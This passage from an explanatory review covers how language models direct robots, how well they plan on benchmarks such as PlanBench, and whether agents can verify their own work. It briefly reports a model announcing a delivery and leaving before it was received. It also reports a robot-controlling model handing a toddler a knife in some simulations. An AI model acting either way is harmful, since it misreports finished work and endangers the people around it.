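In one experiment, a real robot arm had to finish a stack of three blocks and sort food from condiments while the researchers added random errors of a few millimetres to its movements. A baseline that listed the objects only once, at the start, succeeded in 20% of runs. Adding success detection raised this to 40%, adding updated object lists instead raised it to 45%, and adding both raised it to 90%. Without updated lists, the plan left out blocks that had been hidden at the start, and without success detection, the robot never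 retried a failed grasp. Each figure is based on about ten runs per task, so the difference between 40% and 45% is too small to be meaningful, but the jump to 90% is too large to attribute to chance.

The second experiment used SayCan's kitchen and robot. In 120 evaluations, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time on its own, 48.7% with a success detector, and 60.4% with both a success detector and object lists. These rates are lower than in the original study partly because people deliberately made some of the skills fail. When they did, SayCan alone completed 12.5% of the basic manipulation tasks and none of the others, while the full version completed between a third and three quarters, depending on the type of task. A person supplied the object lists, so the 60.4% was achieved with near-perfect object recognition, which no robot had.

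A little arithmetic shows why the quality of the detector matters. Let *q* be the chance that a skill works and *m* the share of failures that the detector misses. If the robot may retry once, the step succeeds with probability

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)*q*

With *q* = 0.8, a five-step job succeeds 33% of the time without retries. A perfect failure detector raises that to 82%, and one that misses a quarter of failures raises it to 66%. These figures assume that the robot can try again after a failure, which it can't if, for example, it drops and breaks an egg. Detectors can also mistake a success for a failure, which leads to a needless retry. Even when the feedback was correct, Huang and colleagues sometimes saw the model ignore it and choose a skill for an object that wasn't there.

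Recognising success is still hard. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports Google's own tests of the model, which takes in continuous video to plan and monitor a robot's work. When the model had to identify which fifth of a task a frame came from, it was right 57.4% of the time, which was better than the competing models but far from dependable. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, though an error of that size can still overfill a cup.

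### Choosing what to do, without arms

Many robots still divide the work as SayCan did. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system in which one model reasons about the task and a second, a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and an instruction into movements. When such a robot fails, it can be hard to tell which model caused the failure. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) tested 19 models on 1,128 tasks that cover both kinds of work, from household instructions to low-level navigation and handling of objects.

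*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a simple robot to separate choosing actions from physically controlling the robot. The company Andon Labs put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot without arms, which already had software for mapping and avoiding obstacles. The model picked actions such as "drive", "take photo" or "send message" in a ReAct-style loop, and its overall job was to deliver butter to someone in the building. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people who didn't know the building or the tasks did the same through a web interface, with the same tools.

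| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Identify the one with butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
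| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Gemini led Claude by only one run in thirty. The gap between models and people is much more reliable, and weak motors can't explain it because people drove the same robot. Some failures were plainly bad choices. Grok 4, another model, announced a delivery and left for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Other failures began with errors in perception or movement. Claude correctly suspected a particular bag, turned to get a better view, overshot, turned back too far and wrote "I'm lost!"

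Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's relatively high score of 60% on route planning to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls, and repeated failed attempts happened to nudge the robot around the corner. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 averaged 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Google had tuned it for reasoning about physical scenes. All these models date from 2025, and later ones might well do much better.

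### General-purpose models take over the arm

SayCan's language model did not control the robot's movements directly. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) identifies the turning point as RT-2 in July 2023, for which Google trained a language model to output robot actions directly. For the next three years, most researchers assumed that this kind of control needed large amounts of robot data. Then, in September 2026, people began connecting GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to cheap robot arms. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with good results after five iterations.

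A painting that someone chose to post is weak evidence of reliability. 虎嗅's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports success counts from two tests that were more controlled. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Deciding what to do is equally easy in both tasks, but the puzzle piece needs precise contact, so a position error that wouldn't matter over a bowl makes the attempt fail.

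In these setups Astra chose where the hand should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint angles. That arrangement suits an arm that can pause between movements. Controlling a four-legged robot's walk directly required a new command every 20 milliseconds. Astra was too slow for this, and the robot kept going for only five seconds.

Tests of Astra also cast doubt on SayCan's use of a fixed menu of ready-made skills. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 25% of the time when it had to pick prepared movements from text descriptions. When it controlled the arms directly from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test, where conventional control software succeeded 30% of the time. A fixed menu may keep a weak planner from suggesting impossible actions, but it may also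 prevent a strong planner from adjusting a movement when nothing on the menu quite fits. Direct control cost about $5 per attempt, and Toloka had to make allowances for the model's delays.

Writing the program in advance avoids the delays. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that researchers developed control programs with Claude, then ran them on a two-armed robot without the model. They repeated each of eight tasks 30 times, and 92% of the trials succeeded. This is good evidence that the finished programs were reliable on those eight tasks, but a program that runs without the model can't call it when something unexpected happens.

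Models have also become much faster at getting a robot to work. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with no robotics expertise formed two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other team. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do it alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on all the tasks the teams had completed. The human teams were beginners, and the comparison measures how quickly the model sets up and programs the robot more than how well the robot moves.

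Progress sped up again in the autumn. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several robot benchmarks. On the five that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% in August 2026 to 43% in November. General-purpose language models now hold the first two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most of the real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

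### New rooms and rehearsed tasks

The test by Artificial Analysis is the clearest recent evidence of how well models direct robots in unfamiliar scenes. Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and task details, such as the melody or the chess position.

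GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without knocking a package. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

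Chess and sums take more thought than putting a dish in a rack, so the models were failing at the physical part of the task. But models can sometimes handle fine contact, since Astra seated the conveyor part every time. Its predecessor struggled with the puzzle piece, but it was using a real arm and had no comparable practice, so the two results can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

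Scores in simulation depend heavily on the model and the tasks. Another Huxiu report, *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* (易, 2026), says that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged a 64.9% success rate over the 42 tasks of RoboDojo Sim, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 29.8%. It warns against treating such a figure as a measure of reliability in a factory.

Google's strongest results are on real robots, but they come from its own tests, mostly on tasks it had prepared for. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) shows a humanoid walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it in a bin on a low shelf. The announcement doesn't report how many attempts this took. It does report that a smaller version of the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

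In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the next version as Google's most capable VLA. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, according to 易. Success rates rose from 5% to 100% for picking up pastries with tongs, from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, and from 0% to 70% for untying a bow.

Google also tried the model on production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, where a humanoid robot sorted car parts into trays with a 96% success rate. The robot had weeks of additional training for the job, so this tested its reliability on a practised task more than its ability to adapt to a new one. Google hasn't published the number of trials, how long the robot ran without a break or how often people had to take over. If each part counts as one task, a 96% success rate would mean 20 failures for someone else to correct in a 500-part shift.

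### When the model misreads the scene

A model that makes good choices when a situation is described in words can make bad ones when it has to perceive the same situation through a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both in text and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

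The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. The contrast with the text versions still matters for anyone testing a robot's planner, because a written scenario gives the model facts that a robot has to work out from its camera.

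## Do these agents plan and reason?

To test planning without the perception errors that robots make, researchers use written problems that state every relevant fact and rule, so the only task is to find a sequence of actions that works.

Language models used to be bad at planning. GPT-4 solved about a third of some simple block-stacking puzzles, and almost none when researchers renamed the actions and objects. On a much harder set of problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved more than the best conventional planning software.

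People explain this progress in three ways. One explanation is that models retrieve partly remembered plans and need outside software to catch the errors. Another is that newer models actually search for plans, and the third credits the whole system of model, tools and checker. The retrieval explanation fits the models of 2022 to 2024 well but later ones badly. It is harder to choose between the other two because the most impressive results come from large systems.

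### A problem with three blocks

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, use the simplest formal version of planning, in which every action has a known result. A problem consists of the possible facts, the available actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action *a* has preconditions, which must be true before it can run. It also has add effects, add(*a*), which are the facts it makes true, and delete effects, del(*a*), which are the facts it makes false. Running the action in state *s* produces the new state

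*s′* = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when that action is taken and every part of the goal is true at the end.

In Blocksworld, the most common test, a hand moves one block at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result |
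|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | C is on A with nothing on top; hand empty | Hand holds C; A is free |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Hand holds C | C is on the table; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is free and on the table; hand empty | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B; C is free | B is on C; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is free and on the table; hand empty | Hand holds A |
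| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A; B is free | A is on B; goal reached |

After step 2, a planner could immediately stack A on B and satisfy half of the goal. But A would then be on top of B, so the planner couldn't pick up B without undoing that work. Because goals can interact in this way, a list of individually sensible steps may not be a plan.

A validator such as VAL checks a plan by applying the rules one action at a time. VAL is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid plan, but it does accept valid plans that are longer than necessary. In one PlanBench example, GPT-4's plan passed with six steps although four would have been enough.

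### Early failures and disguised names

PlanBench includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them, and an older model, InstructGPT-3, solved 6.8%. Part of planning is predicting what actions will do. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a starting state and a list of actions, it predicted the resulting state correctly only 31.8% of the time.

The benchmark also has versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of the actions, objects and facts. The problems are otherwise identical, so the change makes no difference to conventional planning software. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the problems with misleading names, and only 10% when it was given a translation back into ordinary words. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the problems with the original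 names, the most of any ordinary language model tested, but only 0.8% of those with misleading names.

The same study tested o1-preview, an early "reasoning model" that OpenAI trained to write a long private chain of reasoning before answering. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports similar results for another type of problem, where 94% were solved with ordinary names and 52% with disguised ones.

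The improvement didn't extend to long problems. o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 puzzles that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. The researchers also made 100 of the small puzzles impossible by adding a requirement that conflicted with the rest of the goal. The model correctly labelled 27 of them unsolvable and wrote a complete but invalid plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents per problem.

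### Catching up with planning software

In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* still found that even the best of nine models did not plan robustly. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reached a very different conclusion with newer models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A revised version of their study added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The study used 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The domains include running a lift, delivering packages and pushing boxes around a grid. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked the plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. Earlier studies of language models used LAMA for comparison, and Scorpion Maidu won one of the competition's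 tracks.

| Planner or model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the planner solved 23. But Gemini solved only 16 of the problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while the planner solved 31. A test with more rover problems would have put the planner ahead. The test accepted any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners are still far better at finding the shortest one. The planners also used far less computation. The study doesn't include later models such as GPT-6 Astra, so its figures probably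 understate what models could do by late 2026.

### Retrieval with an outside checker

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, make the best-known case that models retrieve plans rather than work them out. They argue that if a model worked out a plan from the rules, it wouldn't fail when the names in a problem changed. In their view, people often mistake general knowledge for planning. For example, a model can write a plausible outline for a wedding, but nobody tests whether each step leaves the next one possible.

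Skeptics also argue that a language model can't be reasoning its way through hard questions, because it uses a fixed amount of computation on each token however hard the question is.

Their proposed remedy, LLM-Modulo, uses the model as a source of guesses:

1. The model writes a candidate plan.
2. Critics examine it. Hard critics check correctness, using a validator such as VAL or a simulator. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
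3. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, which may only ask for another try or may list every error.
4. The cycle repeats until all the hard critics accept a plan or the system reaches its limit.

People help write down the rules of the domain and fill in missing details of the problem. They don't coach the model between attempts, because they could end up doing the planning for it through their hints.

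Any plan the critics accept is correct according to their description of the world. This guarantee is valuable, but it depends on the description being accurate. If the description omits that the oven is broken, VAL will accept a plan that uses it. The model may also never produce a valid plan.

With VAL checking its plans, the system solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% when the names were misleading. If a model had a 4.3% chance of solving each problem with misleading names on each try, matching GPT-4's overall rate, 15 independent tries with a perfect checker would solve about 48% of them (1 − 0.957¹⁵). The much lower actual figure suggests that the model could solve a few of the problems and had almost no chance on the rest, however often the checker rejected its plans.

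On the same kind of problem, o1-preview solved 52.8% without a checker. The problem sets weren't identical, but the gap is large enough to show that a better model can matter more than a perfect checker.

### What drove ReAct's gains

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* tests the retrieval account in an agent. ReAct prompts normally contain two worked examples of the kind of task the agent has to do. The researchers used the household text game from the original ReAct study but replaced both examples with ones of a different kind of task, such as examining an object instead of putting one somewhere. The game's rules and most of its actions stayed the same.

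| Model | Usual ReAct prompt | Examples of another task | Uninformative thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 1.6% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 5.2% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 0% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 6.6% | 30% |

Success rates fell to nearly zero for all four models. Even a small difference between the examples and the task could sharply reduce success. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object in place and the task was to place two.

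The last column shows success rates after the researchers replaced the thoughts in the examples with stock phrases that carried no information about the task. The GPT models did about as well as before or better, so the content of the thoughts can't explain their success. But Claude's success rate fell by almost half, which contradicts the study's broader claim that the content hardly matters. The GPT-4 and Claude results come from only 60 tasks each.

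This is good evidence that the models of early 2024 copied the structure of their examples, but it doesn't apply to the newer models that Corrêa and colleagues tested. The prompts in that study also contained two worked examples, both from domains other than the one in the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 245 problems. GPT-6 Astra had no solved examples of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games to copy when it built its accounts of their rules.

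### Signs of search

The argument from fixed computation is also much weaker now, because a reasoning model can use more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, wrote many more reasoning tokens for the problems with random names. Kambhampati's group partly accepts the change. Valmeekam and colleagues describe earlier models as "approximate retrievers" but o1 as an "approximate reasoner". Their remaining objections concern reliability and cost.

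Random names don't completely rule out the possibility that a model is solving a puzzle from memory, because it can recognise the puzzle by its structure. In its reasoning, Gemini often identified the box-pushing problems as the game Sokoban, even though every name was a random string. It recognised four of the eight domains this way and never mentioned recognising the others.

When the names were disguised, the model went from 141 problems solved to 134 in the four domains it didn't recognise, and from 104 to 97 in the four it did. If its success depended on recognition, the loss should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise. The model might have recognised a domain without writing that it had, but the equal losses are hard to explain by memory of particular puzzles.

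The models sometimes apply a general method instead of retrieving a finished plan or searching among many possibilities. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom. This method is well known and needs little search, but applying it correctly to a new arrangement still requires the model to keep track of where each block is.

A high score alone doesn't establish that a model tracks the state in this way. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model fine-tuned on planning problems got near-perfect results on problems like the ones it was trained on. A model could get such results by learning patterns that fail on other problems.

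Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model that is good at one part of planning isn't necessarily good at another (*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*). They gave 1,040 questions to open models with up to 27 billion parameters, and statistical analysis separated the results into two abilities. One is working out whether an action is possible and what it will change. The other is working out which states are reachable and which facts must become true in any successful plan. In the three-block problem, for example, every valid plan has to free A at some point.

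In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of success on two abilities. For example, if those chances were 90% and 20%, the chance of a correct answer would be 18%, and perfecting the stronger ability would raise it only to 20%. Larger language models and longer reasoning improved the step-by-step ability but hardly changed the other. Most models did no better with an agent harness that had files for recording visited states and dead ends than with ordinary written reasoning.

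Findings from these small models may not apply to frontier models. Still, Huang and colleagues identify a plausible reason why a model can simulate actions well and still pursue an impossible goal, as o1-preview did.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models have a more basic limit. They used puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

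The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles had about eight or nine disks. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the models were shortening their answers because the full lists of moves were too long. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the moves for 12 or 13 disks. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones, though he ran too few trials for a firm result.

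Output limits can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first illegal or mistaken move typically came at around move 40 of 255, whereas a model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks.

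Lawsen was also right that another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left together, has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat. The Apple study counted the models' answers to those unsolvable versions as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the larger puzzles and pointed out that models had already failed with three pairs, where 11 crossings are enough.

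But not all reasoning models failed this way. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size the Apple study used for three pairs. It also solved a version with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work. The puzzle was therefore harder for it when there were few correct routes than when the route was long, as one would expect of a system that searches.

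The Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without mistakes, rather than whether it can plan. The standard algorithm determines every move, so a model that knows it doesn't need to search. An agent that can run code can write a program to generate the moves instead of working through them itself. But a correct program is weak evidence of reasoning, because the solution appears in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues give this as their reason for not allowing tools.

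*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how much a system can add to the model it uses. The researchers used separate model calls for each move of a 20-disk puzzle that needs just over a million moves. The system chose each move by vote, discarded answers that looked unreliable, and finished the puzzle without an error. Because the researchers had divided the task into single moves beforehand, the result is evidence that the whole system can execute steps reliably, but hardly any evidence that the model can plan.

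### A proof from 10,000 agents

The strongest case for crediting the whole system comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time, resolving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company used roughly 10,000 agents, an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and millions of dollars of computation.

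According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours. They had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens on this problem. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Lean is a sound verifier, so the proof is correct even if the agents were unreliable. But Lean checks the theorem as the agents wrote it, so mathematicians still have to confirm that this formal statement matches the original question. Lean also only accepts or rejects steps and doesn't choose them. If a proof required just 100 decisions with ten options each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and 2.7 million messages could cover only a tiny fraction of them, so the model must have been very good at choosing which steps to try.

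Full checking also came later here than in LLM-Modulo, where a checker examines every candidate and its criticisms guide the next one. The full translation into Lean came after the agents had arrived at a solution, so they had to judge for themselves whether their argument worked. They may have used smaller checks earlier, in which case more of their success would be due to the tools.

No complete proof had been published for a model to copy, but the agents could still have relied on published ideas. Scientific American describes how the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa found a possible way to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge followed it with the help of Anthropic's models, and by August they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. People disputed how much OpenAI owed to others' work. If the agents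 started from a known approach, they still had to complete a long argument that nobody had published, but they had less to discover.

According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's mathematicians also directed the agents. The company tried its model on several other major problems too, using another 2.2 million messages. The proof is therefore strong evidence that this model, inside this system, could produce new and correct mathematics, but it is little evidence of how often the model would succeed or what one agent could do alone.

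### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would vary the model and the checker independently. Researchers could run an older and a newer model on the same problems, each with and without VAL, and give all four combinations the same number of tokens. If models mainly retrieve plans, neither should do well on unfamiliar problems, with or without the checker. If a model can search, it should produce many valid plans on its first attempt. If success depends mostly on the system, both models should do poorly alone and much better with the checker.

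The problems would need new rules as well as new names, since Gemini recognised Sokoban from its structure. A computer could generate random sets of actions and keep those that lead to problems of suitable difficulty. Each solvable problem could have a nearly identical version with no solution. A model that relies on resemblance would tend to give both the same answer, while one that explores the consequences of its actions should often recognise which one is solvable.

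For discoveries like the Navier–Stokes proof, the failed attempts would be the most useful evidence. OpenAI could publish how many supposedly complete proofs the agents produced before the correct one, and how the agents found the errors. Rerunning the search with 10 or 100 agents, without the mathematicians' guidance, would show how much the result depended on the number of agents and on that guidance. A model trained only on material from before Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work could show whether the agents needed their idea as a starting point.

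## Can an agent tell whether its own work is correct?

Sound verifiers such as VAL and Lean cover only a small share of the work people give agents. In most jobs the agent has to decide for itself whether it has finished, usually by running a few checks and interpreting the results.

In 2023, language models were poor at judging their own answers. When researchers asked them to review an answer without new information, accuracy usually fell. By 2026, agents almost always tested their work by running it, and they fixed many mistakes that way. But they still missed a large share of their errors, so a passed check was often weak evidence that the work was right.

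### Is checking easier than solving?

Finding a solution can take far more work than checking one. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. With 15 points and three colours there are about 14 million possible colourings, but checking one takes just one comparison per link.

If language models had the same advantage, a model could improve without outside help by writing several answers and keeping one that passed its own check. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, doubt that they do. Checking is quick for a program that goes through the links one at a time. A model that judges an answer by its resemblance to training text doesn't run that procedure, so the procedure's speed doesn't help it. A model may also repeat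 its original mistake when it reviews its answer. For example, a model that mistakes a line-counting command for a word-counting one will probably approve its own use of that command.

A lot depends on what evidence the reviewer has. Take the agent that counts the lines of a log containing "timeout" and saves the number in a file:

- In unaided self-critique, the model rereads its command and judges whether it looks right. It gets no new information.
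- In a grounded check, the agent gets evidence from the environment, for example by opening the file or running the command again. A model still interprets that evidence, as in Voyager's critic.
- A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Here it could be a script that compares the file with the true count.

A grounded check doesn't help if the agent picks the wrong test. Suppose the agent counts the lines of the log that contain "timeout", but some lines spell it "Timeout". The agent's command is case-sensitive, so it misses those lines, and running it again gives the same wrong number. A case-insensitive search would expose the error.

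### Reflexion and CRITIC

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent attempt a task several times and, after each failure, write a short note about what went wrong. The harness adds the notes to the prompt for the next attempt, and the model's weights stay the same. In one household game, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent took the mug from a desk that also held a lamp, then went to a different desk and tried to use a lamp there. Its note recorded where the lamp was, and the second attempt succeeded. Over repeated attempts, a ReAct agent with such notes completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

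The agent often had help in recognising its failures. In the household game, a handwritten rule triggered a new attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. For questions about facts, the harness compared each answer with the correct one. The agent relied on its own tests only in the programming experiments, where GPT-4 wrote up to six for each function.

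With those tests, GPT-4's success rate rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on a similar set called MBPP. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. When a wrong program passes, the agent stops and submits it.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 52% when it wrote notes without running tests, 60% when it ran tests without writing notes, and 68% when it did both. Eight percentage points is only four problems, so the differences are uncertain. But a plausible cause of the drop to 52% is that, without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program already worked and went on making harmful edits.

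*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) supplied the model with outside evidence. To check a factual answer, the model writes a search query and the harness returns an extract from the top web page. The model then writes a critique and a corrected answer, for up to three rounds. For maths, the model writes a program and gets the result of running it. The table shows the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that were correct.

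| Test | First answer | Critique without the tool | Critique with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual questions) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| TabMWP (maths from tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

Search accounted for most of the improvement on the factual questions, where the model may not know the answer. On the maths questions, ChatGPT kept most of the gain without running any code, so the evidence that tools are essential is much weaker. The correction step also spoiled some correct answers, since the AmbigNQ score rose from 62.0% to 69.6% when the harness corrected only the wrong ones.

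### Self-correction without the answer key

An agent doing real work doesn't have the correct answer, so it can't use it to decide when to stop. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how much some earlier results had depended on using the correct answer this way. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the harness stopped the process as soon as the answer was correct, while in the other the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

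| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews, no answer key | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, a score cannot fall, because the model never gets a chance to change a right answer. The key helps even more on the common-sense questions because they are multiple choice. As Stechly and colleagues point out, a model can solve such a question by elimination if it avoids repeating rejected answers.

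Without the answer key, the models changed too many right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell sharply on the common-sense questions, probably because the wrong options look relevant and a request for a review suggests that something is wrong. Huang and colleagues tried several wordings of the request with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, but none made the revised answers more accurate than the first ones.

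Huang and colleagues found two other problems with earlier claims. A debate between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on school maths using nine responses, but taking the most common of nine independent responses scored 88.2%. The extra answers therefore explained the gain better than the debate did. In a constrained writing task, published scores had risen from 44.0% to 67.0% with self-correction, partly because the review prompt explained the task better than the original prompt. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%.

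### GPT-4 as its own verifier

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4's self-critique on problems where software can check whether an answer is correct. They used 100 problems of each of four types: graph colouring, the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld, Blocksworld with disguised names, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.

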